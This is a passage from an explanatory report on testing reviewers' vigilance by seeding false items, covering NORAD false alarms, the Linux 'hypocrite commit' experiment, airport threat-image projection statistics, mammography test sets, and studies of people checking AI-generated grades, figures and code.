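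The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, though he was not aboard. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that officials woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he heard that the other warning systems showed no launches. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident in the press and complained to President Carter.

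Nobody was testing the officers that night, but the incident matters to anyone who plants false cases. A realistic test got into a system whose users had no way to recognise it, and independent information from other sensors ended the alarm. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, to keep test data off the live computers. Vigilance testers can't copy that remedy, because reviewers would know they were being tested if the test were moved out of live work. Instead, testers should avoid planting false items where the worst response to one would be irreversible.

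A second set of false alarms, in June 1980, came from messages that NORAD sent to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning but reported zero missiles. A faulty component changed that number, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then changed the line checks to an ordinary test format. A seeded item has to look real to the reviewer, but the systems and people that receive it afterward need a label that identifies it as a test, even if part of the message is garbled.

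### Testing people who have not agreed

Houston's laboratory tests its own analysts, but in 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested people who did not work for them, maintainers of the Linux *kernel*. The kernel is the core of Linux, an operating system that anyone can help write. Volunteers and paid developers email proposed changes, called patches, and maintainers review each one before accepting it.

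In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) say they found three minor bugs, each close to a weakness that lacked only one condition to become a security hole. For each, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that fully or partly fixed the bug but also added the missing condition. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked him not to use the patch and sent a correct version. They also say that no flawed patch entered Linux. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed their university's contributions and agreed, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

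Accounts of the results differ. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that the researchers' later summary listed five patches from two invented accounts. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* says that maintainers rejected four flawed patches, which would mean that they were more vigilant than Wu and Lu suggested. Even if maintainers had approved three out of three flawed patches, their true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 30% to 100%, so the experiment could show that a flawed patch might get through, but not how often.

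Wu and Lu argued that they had studied a process, not individuals, collected no personal data and exposed a weakness that endangered everyone who uses Linux. The university's ethics board had agreed that this was not research on human subjects, though Wu and Lu consulted it only after people objected. They admitted wasting maintainers' time. In an open letter in April 2021, which It's FOSS quotes, Lu and his colleagues said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches.

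Others defended the experiment. On the kernel's mailing list, Giacomo Tesio (2021) thanked the researchers for a valuable discovery and compared them to the children who see that the emperor has no clothes. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader pointed out that a real attacker would not have confessed afterwards. He thought that judging a bad patch by the same rules as medical abuses trivialised the abuses, and noted that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking them.

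Another reader replied that phishing tests have a senior manager's approval, and that employees accept monitoring when they agree to the terms for using their employer's systems. Neither was true of the maintainers. A third reader cited the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US rules on human research, which requires that people be able to choose what happens to them. One of the four researchers who had first complained to the conference that accepted the paper wrote that wasting someone's time without consent is itself a harm. He accepted that some studies can't work if participants know about them, but said an independent committee must then oversee the study closely. Willy Tarreau (2021) reminded Tesio that many patch reviewers do this work in the evening, in their spare time.

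The researchers' reason for not asking permission is weaker than it looks. Reviewers and their leaders can know that tests happen, as the screeners at the European airport did, as long as the reviewers don't know *which* item is false. Houston's analysts know about their programme and still recognised only 6% of the tests. Wu and Lu (2021) came to a similar view, withdrawing their paper two days after the open letter and writing that they should have sought community leaders' approval beforehand. Knowing about the programme may make reviewers more careful than usual, as a later section discusses, but this is a reason to interpret the score cautiously rather than to keep the programme secret.

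Approval from leaders doesn't settle whether it is fair to test reviewers who are volunteers. An employee who dislikes being tested has at least a contract, a manager and perhaps a union, but a volunteer maintainer who never agreed to be tested can only leave. It is probably fairest to tell volunteers about the programme when they join, let them opt out, and tell them afterwards about every test they received.

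### What a programme costs

Materials for disguised tests are mostly cheap. In 2018 Houston spent nothing on them for firearms and DNA because it used weapons and samples it already had, but it spent about $10,500 on materials for announced tests in those fields. Blood was the exception, with materials costing $28,901 for disguised tests and $1,765 for announced ones. Staff cost more than materials. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

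Seeded cases take more of reviewers' time as the seeding rate rises. Houston aimed for test cases equal to 5% of the casework it completed, or about 71 a month. At a 3% rate, a benefits reviewer would spend more than six working days a year on fictitious applicants, and if the office has no spare capacity, real applicants wait longer. It would be better to budget for the extra staff time than to pause seeding on busy days. Reviewers may well miss the most errors on those days, in which case the test would make them look more vigilant than they are.

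Lost trust is harder to plan for. In April 2021, months after the Minnesota experiment, the same university group sent more faulty patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took them for another deception, asked maintainers to refuse the university's contributions and called for a review of all its earlier ones. The advisory board soon found that the new patches appeared to be honest mistakes, but the review was already under way. According to one LWN reader, the board's report thanked 85 developers for helping with it. The experiment had involved a few patches of fewer than five lines each, but once maintainers knew that some of the university's patches had been deliberately flawed, they could no longer assume that its other errors were accidental.

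### Conditions for a safe programme

An organisation should meet these conditions before it puts a false item into live work:

- Someone with authority over the process has approved the test, and reviewers know that tests take place.
- If every safeguard failed, the organisation could still undo the result. Otherwise it should test on a copy of the system and accept that the test is an announced one.
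- Two separate stops keep a missed item from reaching the public, and a third prevents a caught item from setting off an emergency response.
- A named person can check within minutes whether an item is a test, using a log that doesn't depend on the software that inserted it. Until that person confirms that it is a test, everyone treats it as real.
- People whose names, systems or databases the test borrows have agreed to this in advance.
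- The tester regularly accounts for every item, removes it from the organisation's records and statistics, and stops the programme if one is missing.
- The budget covers the reviewers' extra time, so that real cases don't wait for false ones.

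## Scoring reviewers and checking the scores against real detection

After the test, the tester has a list of seeded items, each marked as a hit or a miss. Suppose a benefits reviewer rejected 18 of her 20 seeded cases. Her hit rate on those cases was 90%, but the office wants to know her rate over thousands of cases, and 20 are too few to establish it.

### How far chance can move a score

A 95% confidence interval is a range that a tester calculates in such a way that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of the ranges would contain the reviewer's true rate. A common formula for it, with *p* for the observed hit rate, *n* for the number of seeded items and *z* = 1.96, is

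[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 hits out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103%. That formula is unreliable when the sample is small and the hit rate is near 100%, as it often is in tests of good reviewers.

A reviewer who catches all 60 seeded errors in a test could still have a miss rate near 5%. If her true miss rate is *m*, her chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after a run without a miss is 3 divided by the number of errors, so the tester would need to see about 300 caught in a row to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

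This matters most when an office sets a pass mark. Suppose it requires a hit rate of at least 70%.

| Seeded items per reviewer | Chance that a reviewer with a true hit rate of 80% fails | Chance that a reviewer with a true hit rate of 60% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

If an office tested 100 equally good reviewers on 20 items each, about nine would fail by chance, and the office might then look for the cause of a difference that doesn't exist. The calculation accounts only for chance. If the seeded items are easier to catch than real errors, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, and making it longer won't correct that.

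### Why a hit rate needs a false alarm rate beside it

A reviewer can also raise her hit rate by rejecting more of everything. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, measured how much this can change a score. They reanalysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners judged 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. For half of the images, the screeners worked as they would at the checkpoint. For the rest, they had to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers left them out. The other 21 produced these averages:

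| | Working as usual | Passing a bag only if every object looked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, items known from training | 79% | 90% |
| Hit rate, new items | 58% | 71% |
| False alarm rate | 9% | 25% |
| d′, known items | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| d_a, known items | 2.03 | 2.08 |

The same people's hit rate rose by more than ten points, but they would also send 250 of every 1,000 harmless bags for a hand search instead of 90. Their typical time for correctly passing a harmless bag rose from about 6 seconds to more than 9. Eye tracking showed that they looked directly at about the same share of the prohibited items either way, so their hit rate rose because they were readier to reject what they saw.

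Between the two conditions d′ fell, as if the screeners had become worse at telling threats from harmless objects, while d_a, which allows threats to vary more than harmless bags, stayed about the same. Its formula is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)]

where *s* is the spread of the evidence from sound items divided by the spread of the evidence from flawed ones. When *s* is 1, the formula gives d′. Hofer and Schwaninger had recommended adding another measure, A′, to d′ when scoring screeners, but A′ fell in this experiment as well.

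A tester can estimate *s* by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision. Counting only the most confident rejections gives one pair of hit and false alarm rates, adding the less confident ones gives another, and so on. The z values of these pairs lie roughly on a straight line whose slope is *s*. Sterchi and colleagues did this with 124 screeners, found a slope of about 0.54, and recommended reporting d_a with *s* set to 0.5 alongside d′ where no better estimate exists. An office that reviews documents would have to measure its own slope.

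A reviewer's false alarm rate is easy to measure when real errors are very rare. If one ordinary case in 10,000 is flawed, nearly every ordinary case she rejects is sound, so her rejection rate on ordinary cases is practically her false alarm rate, and a month's work supplies thousands of such cases. If an AI system gets 5% of cases wrong, many of her rejections will be correct, so the tester has to seed cases known to be sound or have someone recheck a sample of her rejections.

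### Separating lasting differences from luck

To compare reviewers with one another, the tester needs to know how much of the variation in their scores comes from lasting differences between them. That share is the reliability. Classical test theory treats each person's observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a chance error e. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up, so

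reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

With a reliability of 0.8, real differences account for 80% of the variance in scores and chance for the other 20%.

Nobody can observe T, but a tester can split each person's results in half and check whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other. Buser and colleagues did this with 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. For each half-year, they put each screener's events in order, paired neighbouring events and split each pair at random between the two halves. They then correlated the screeners' hit rates on the two halves and averaged the result over 10,000 random splits.

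This correlation understates the reliability of the full set, because each half contains only half of the events. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a test becomes *k* times as long, the true differences between people stay the same, but the error variance of the average score shrinks to 1/*k* of what it was. Putting this into the definition of reliability, with *r* for the reliability of the original test, gives

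new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the two halves correlate at 0.54, the reliability of the full set is 1.08/1.54, or 0.70. Turned round, the formula gives the length a test needs:

*k* = target × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × (1 − target))

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes 0.27/0.07, or nearly four times as many items.

The formula assumes that all items are interchangeable, but projected threats are not, since each one appears in a different bag. Buser and colleagues therefore checked the formula by measuring the correlation for halves of 5 to 50 events. A curve calculated from the 25-event result alone fitted the other results well in every half-year, so they could work out how many events each screener needed.

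| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Screeners with too few | Events needed, eighth half-year | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The share of screeners with too few events grew partly because events became less frequent. The exclusion figures reported by Buser and colleagues imply that the average fell from about 340 events per screener in the first half-year to under 200 in the eighth. The airport explained that more screeners were working part-time in other areas or on machines outside the study.

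The number of events *needed* doubled because hit rates rose. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first five half-years and continued to climb. Rising hit rates lower reliability even as each person's score becomes more precise. As an invented example, suppose every reviewer judges 100 seeded items.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average true hit rate | 80% | 92% |
| Spread of true hit rates (standard deviation) | 6 points | 2.5 points |
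| Chance error in one person's score (standard deviation) | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Reliability | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Items needed for a reliability of 0.7 | about 100 | about 270 |

The scores are more accurate than before, but the reviewers are now so alike that even small errors in the scores change their ranking. A fall in reliability is therefore not evidence that a team has become worse, and it may not matter to an office that only needs to know whether everyone is above 85%.

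Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved through experience, training and selection or had learned to recognise the projected items. A screener who worked all four years at the average pace would have seen roughly 2,800 projections from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each. She would have seen each picture only once or twice, so she could hardly have memorised them. But each object appeared in four pictures, so she may have seen each gun or bomb five or six times and become familiar with it. An office can test for familiarity by holding back some seeded errors and introducing a few each year. If reviewers catch the new errors only as often as reviewers caught old ones of similar difficulty when first seen, familiarity explains the rise. If they catch more, they have probably improved.

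For airports, Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest threats when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also found faults in the earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger, which had reported much lower reliability for cabin baggage. That study did not account for how many events each screener had seen, split its data into two parts of different sizes, and did not correct for the split. The Spearman–Brown correction raises its seven-month correlation of 0.33 to only about 0.50, so the missing correction alone doesn't explain the difference. When Hofer and Schwaninger compared successive periods instead of alternate days, they found correlations of up to 0.58 for cabin baggage and 0.75 for checked baggage. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%.

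### Do projected threats predict real detection?

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as a screener's skill at spotting the image artefacts that some projections contain. To check, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, all with the prohibited item in a bag. For each covert test, they calculated the screener's hit rate on all projections in the half-year before and the half-year after it. They controlled for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and how difficult the airport had judged the test to be.

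Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test (the paper's text gives 1.481 and its results table 1.463). Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. With an odds ratio of 1.46, a screener one standard deviation above the average TIP score would find about 85% of the items, and a screener one standard deviation below it about 72%. The uncertainty in the estimate allows an odds ratio from about 1.25 to 1.7.

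The difficulty of a covert test mattered far more than which screener took it. At the model's reference checkpoint and machine, an average screener would detect a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. Covert tests are therefore a poor way to grade individual screeners, who each took only two or three. The 79% detection rate also depends on the mix of tests the airport chose, and it may be too high because the airport ran the tests itself, as US airports did.

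The hit rate in covert tests was lower than the hit rate on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on TIP should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. An airport can therefore use TIP to rank screeners, but not to estimate how many weapons they miss. The ranking has weaknesses too, because part of the link between TIP scores and covert test results might come from what screeners learned from the tests. Staff discussed each result with the screeners involved, and the TIP scores include the six months after each test. A cleaner study would use only projections from before the test.

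Previous evidence was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave TSA officers 72 simulated bag images on a tablet and found that those who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. In a 2017 conference poster on the same work, they disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that aims to predict and assess the performance of aviation security staff. According to Buser and colleagues, they also compared officers' TIP scores with their covert-test results and found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

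A weak correlation is what a tester should expect when the covert tests are few, even if both methods measure exactly the same skill. Chance errors in either score dilute the link, so that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose screeners' true hit rates in covert tests average 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each screener takes five tests. The reliability of the covert-test scores would be only about 0.17. If the TIP scores have a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores could be at most √(0.8 × 0.17), or 0.37. An observed correlation of 0.31 would then be close to the maximum, and a small study could easily fail to detect the link. This is why Buser and colleagues needed more than a thousand covert tests, pooled across hundreds of screeners, to see it clearly.

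### Test sets and daily practice in mammography

Radiology allows a comparison with real outcomes, because cancer registries eventually record many of the tumours that radiologists missed. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave each of 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms. About two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set of 110. Some sets had 15 cancers and others 30, and some had more cancers that were hard to see. The researchers compared each radiologist's test results with their record in the clinic.

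Across all five sets, the correlation between the share of abnormal cases that radiologists recognised in the test and the share of cancers they found in practice was 0.15, which chance could easily produce. (On the test, an abnormal case was one that a panel of experts would have called back for further examination.) The composition of the set made a difference:

- For sets with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, the correlation was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.69.
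- For sets with 30 cancers, it was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero.

A correlation of 0.46 is modest. A radiologist in the lower half on the test would have about a 65% chance of being in the lower half in practice, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.15, the figure would be about 55%. The researchers also compared many combinations of sets and measures, so one was likely to look better than the rest by luck.

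Easy cancers don't help because nearly everyone finds them. Miglioretti and colleagues were less sure why a lower share of cancers should make a test more realistic. It may bring the reviewer's criterion closer to the one used in the clinic, which would fit the prevalence effect. But even 15 cancers in 109 images is 14%, many times the rate in ordinary screening, and the radiologists knew the sets contained extra cancers.

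Earlier studies disagree about which skills test sets predict. Among 27 US radiologists, the ability to correctly clear healthy women on a test correlated with the same ability in practice (0.41), but the ability to find cancers did not. A study of 20 radiologists found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between several measures, but none for clearing healthy women on the test. A British study of 39 readers found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41.

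Clinical hit rates are themselves imprecise because cancer is rare. The 58 radiologists with enough cancers to compare with the first four sets had read an average of 26 cancers in three years, and some had read only 10. A radiologist who found 23 of 26 could have a true hit rate from about 71% to 96%. This uncertainty limits how strongly clinical hit rates can correlate with test scores. The radiologists also read the test images as scanned film on their own computers or a laptop, which gave them a poorer view than they had in the clinic.

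Buser and colleagues had two advantages over this kind of test set. Their screeners met the seeded items during live work, and each saw about 1,000 on average, whereas a radiologist's score for finding cancers was based on 15 or 30. If an office can't seed live work, its exam scores will probably be poor predictors of who will catch real errors, especially if the exam is short, easy and full of seeded flaws.

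### Estimating how many real errors remain

An organisation can also use the hit rate on seeded errors to help estimate how many real errors its reviewers have missed. Software engineers use the same idea to judge how well they have tested a program. Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that if the planted faults resemble the real ones, testers should find about the same share of both.

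Suppose that an auditor plants 50 errors in a year's decisions and reviewers find 40 of them, along with 24 real errors. They found 80% of the planted errors, so the estimated number of real errors is

24 / (40/50) = 30

and six remain undetected. But if real errors are only half as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers found 40% of them. There were then 24/0.4 = 60 real errors, and 36 remain. A difference in difficulty that nobody measured has multiplied the undetected errors by six.

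Chance matters less here. The confidence interval for 40 hits out of 50 runs from about 67% to 89%, which gives an estimated total of 27 to 36 real errors. Chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers find, but neither effect would ordinarily explain the difference between 30 and 60.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of whether seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Different programmers had independently written 17 Pascal programs to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions of these programs, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Some seeded errors were very hard to find and others were easy, and the same was true of the programmers' own mistakes. Seeded errors can therefore be as hard to find as real ones, but a particular set may not have the right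 mix of easy and hard ones. *Seeded Faults and Their Locations Design* treats finding representative faults as the method's main difficulty and uses a classification of faults to decide which to seed.

A tester can reduce the problem by sorting errors into classes and making a separate estimate for each. In the example, suppose that reviewers found 28 of 30 easy planted errors and 12 of 20 hard ones, and that 7 of the 24 real errors they found were easy and 17 were hard. The estimate is then 7/0.93 + 17/0.6, or about 36 real errors, so about 12 remain undetected instead of six. The overall hit rate gave a lower estimate because most of the real errors were hard ones, which reviewers often miss.

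Another check needs no planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 real errors, and a second, independently reviewing the same decisions, finds 20, including 16 of those 24. She has found two-thirds of the errors he found. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, there were 20/(2/3) = 30. This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors. If the estimate of the total from planted errors is even lower, the planted errors were probably too easy.

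### What each level of reliability can support

Buser and colleagues follow the textbook advice to require a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for decisions about groups. If a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The table shows how many seeded items are needed to reach these levels, averaged over the eight half-years at the airport. The third column gives the share of people whose score puts them in the wrong half of the group, assuming that true scores and errors follow bell curves.

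| Reliability | Seeded items per person | People placed in the wrong half | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 44 | 27% | A result for the whole team |
| 0.7 | 125 | 18% | Deciding whom to look at more closely, or forming matched groups for a trial |
| 0.8 | 214 | 15% | Extra training |
| 0.9 | 481 | 10% | Decisions about someone's job, together with other evidence |

If the benefits office's reviewers differ from one another as much as the screeners did, seeding 0.1% of cases, or 44 items per reviewer a year, would give scores a reliability of only 0.45. Seeding 1% would give each reviewer 220 items in six months, enough for a reliability of 0.8, and 440 in a year, almost enough for 0.9. Some airports tie bonuses or penalties to TIP scores, but by the end of the study no screener at this airport had seen enough projections in six months for a reliability of 0.9.

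Reliability describes a whole group's scores. To judge one reviewer, the office can also check whether her entire confidence interval lies below its minimum. If the minimum is 80%, the office can be reasonably sure that her true rate is too low only if she catches no more than 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 72 of 100. A reviewer who catches 75 of 100 should get another hundred before anyone draws a conclusion.

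Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average on a second test, because luck contributed to them. The best estimate of a person's true score is

group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

If the average score is 80% and the reliability is 0.7, a reviewer who scored 60% probably has a true hit rate of about 66%. Reviewers who scored 60% could therefore improve by six points on the next set of items even if retraining had no effect. To find out whether retraining works, the office should retrain a random half of the low scorers first and compare them with the others on that next set.

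## Testing people who review AI decisions

Someone who reviews an AI system's decisions starts with an answer, such as a grade, a figure or a piece of code, and has to decide whether to disagree with it, whereas a screener at an X-ray machine has to form her own opinion of each bag. When researchers showed deliberately wrong AI outputs to teachers, online workers and programmers, the reviewers accepted many of the errors. Staff at a child-welfare hotline seem to have done better when a software fault gave them wrong risk scores.

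### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people accept an error more readily when they think an AI made it. They randomly divided 1,339 Greek schoolteachers into four groups. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were right. Every exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw an exercise with one, which deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

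The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points out.

| Grade already on the exercise | Average error, colleague's grade | Average error, AI's grade | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

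The last column adjusts for differences between the teachers in each group, such as age and experience, so it shows an effect on harsh grades of 0.30, although the two averages differ by 0.20. The adjusted effect gives the 22% increase that the researchers report, while the plain averages give 14%. Both increases are small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected whatever the label. Even when they thought a colleague had been too harsh, they removed only about half of the error on average.

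With generous grades, the label made no measurable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on harsh grades. Teachers also corrected less of the error. Some may have done so on purpose, because several wrote that they consider a child's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

An unfairly harsh grade corresponds to a wrongly refused application in the benefits office, so the Greek result is a reason to report hit rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

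It is less clear why the label mattered. After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues concluded from these ratings that belief in the AI's competence accounts for most of the label's effect on harsh grades. But the teachers had already chosen a grade, so they may have been justifying it. In both versions, they also rated the colleague as more able than the AI. Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant (Dolan 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Asking reviewers whether they trust an AI system is therefore a poor substitute for seeding errors.

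The AI label had its largest effect on harsh grades, between 0.44 and 0.53 points, among teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between groups. Still, the results are no reason to assume that an organisation's most technically confident staff will be the best at checking AI.

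Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the 5 moved their grades towards it. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial, is designed to measure this. One group of teachers grades without a suggestion, another sees an AI's grades, some of which are wrong, and a third sees those grades with the AI's reasons.

### Which errors people miss

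In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used more items than the study of Greek teachers and planted several kinds of error instead of one. They paid 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through a website for research participants, to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a statement of the company's emissions for a particular year and category, "according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, and they modelled the errors on ones that a language model had made in earlier work.

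| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen and required, for example, a company-wide total in tonnes. People who caught four out of five swapped digits still missed most of the errors that could be found only by applying a rule. This resembles the split between mechanical and conceptual errors in audit. It matters more with AI, because a reviewer who catches every typing error may come to believe that she is catching everything.

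One table could lead people into the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct AI figure. Recognising that the figure was correct took specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in disagreeing. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers interpret this as lower engagement, but a stricter criterion for rejecting figures would produce the same pattern. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with typing (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. In an office where flaws are rare and serious, though, the additional misses matter more than the avoided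 false alarms. If the benefits office demands a written reason for every override and none for an approval, it should expect reviewers to approve more errors.

Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the other half. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably, and although they raised more false alarms, they were more accurate overall. The Greek study made a different comparison, so its finding that distrust didn't help doesn't necessarily contradict this one. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, all of whom saw figures from an AI, while Goulas and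 colleagues compared similar teachers who saw different labels.

### Checking without finding the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as they reviewed the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs by itself. Each person completed six short programming tasks in Python. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, an error that passed the checks. Participants had to get a passing result before handing in their work, but were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

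Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The researchers coded each participant's messages, tests and edits to see how far the checking got.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
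| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects in other ways, such as by reading the code directly.

In a task called Billing, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would probably not reveal the error. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error immediately, because the balance should be zero but the program would still show the full charge.

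In 23 of the tasks, people did only general checks. In another five, they produced a result that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. So a supervisor who counted how many reviewers ran an extra check would have scored them above 90%, more than twice their hit rate.

Participants' confidence was no better a guide. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect. Activity was misleading too. People who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing than those who missed it (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke counts, cursor movement and smartwatch readings didn't distinguish the two groups. Time was more informative, as participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the defects they fixed and 6 on those they missed. But in the emissions study, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether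 they judged it correctly or not. An office therefore can't reliably tell from activity logs whether its reviewers catch errors.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that experienced developers also use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

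The 39% fix rate depends heavily on the choice of defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the Billing task and 8% of those in the hardest task, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks. With other defects, the same people might have fixed 20% or 60%.

### Whether an obvious error makes people more careful

If people relax because an AI usually seems right, an early mistake might put them on guard. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in misses, false alarms or accuracy on those seven.

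That is good evidence against a lasting first impression, at least over ten items. It is weaker evidence about people who have come to rely on a good system, because nobody in the experiment saw one. The AI got four out of ten figures wrong in one group and seven out of ten in the other, and the instructions had already shown everyone an example of a wrong figure, so both groups had reason to be suspicious throughout.

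In the coding study, a visible failure seemed to make participants more vigilant only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. It fits visual search experiments in which the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen images.

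Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks addressed what could go wrong in that particular task. The researchers can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice. One participant also said the results had made them suspect a trap, so part of the gain may come from learning that the tasks contained hidden errors.

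### When a real fault produced wrong scores

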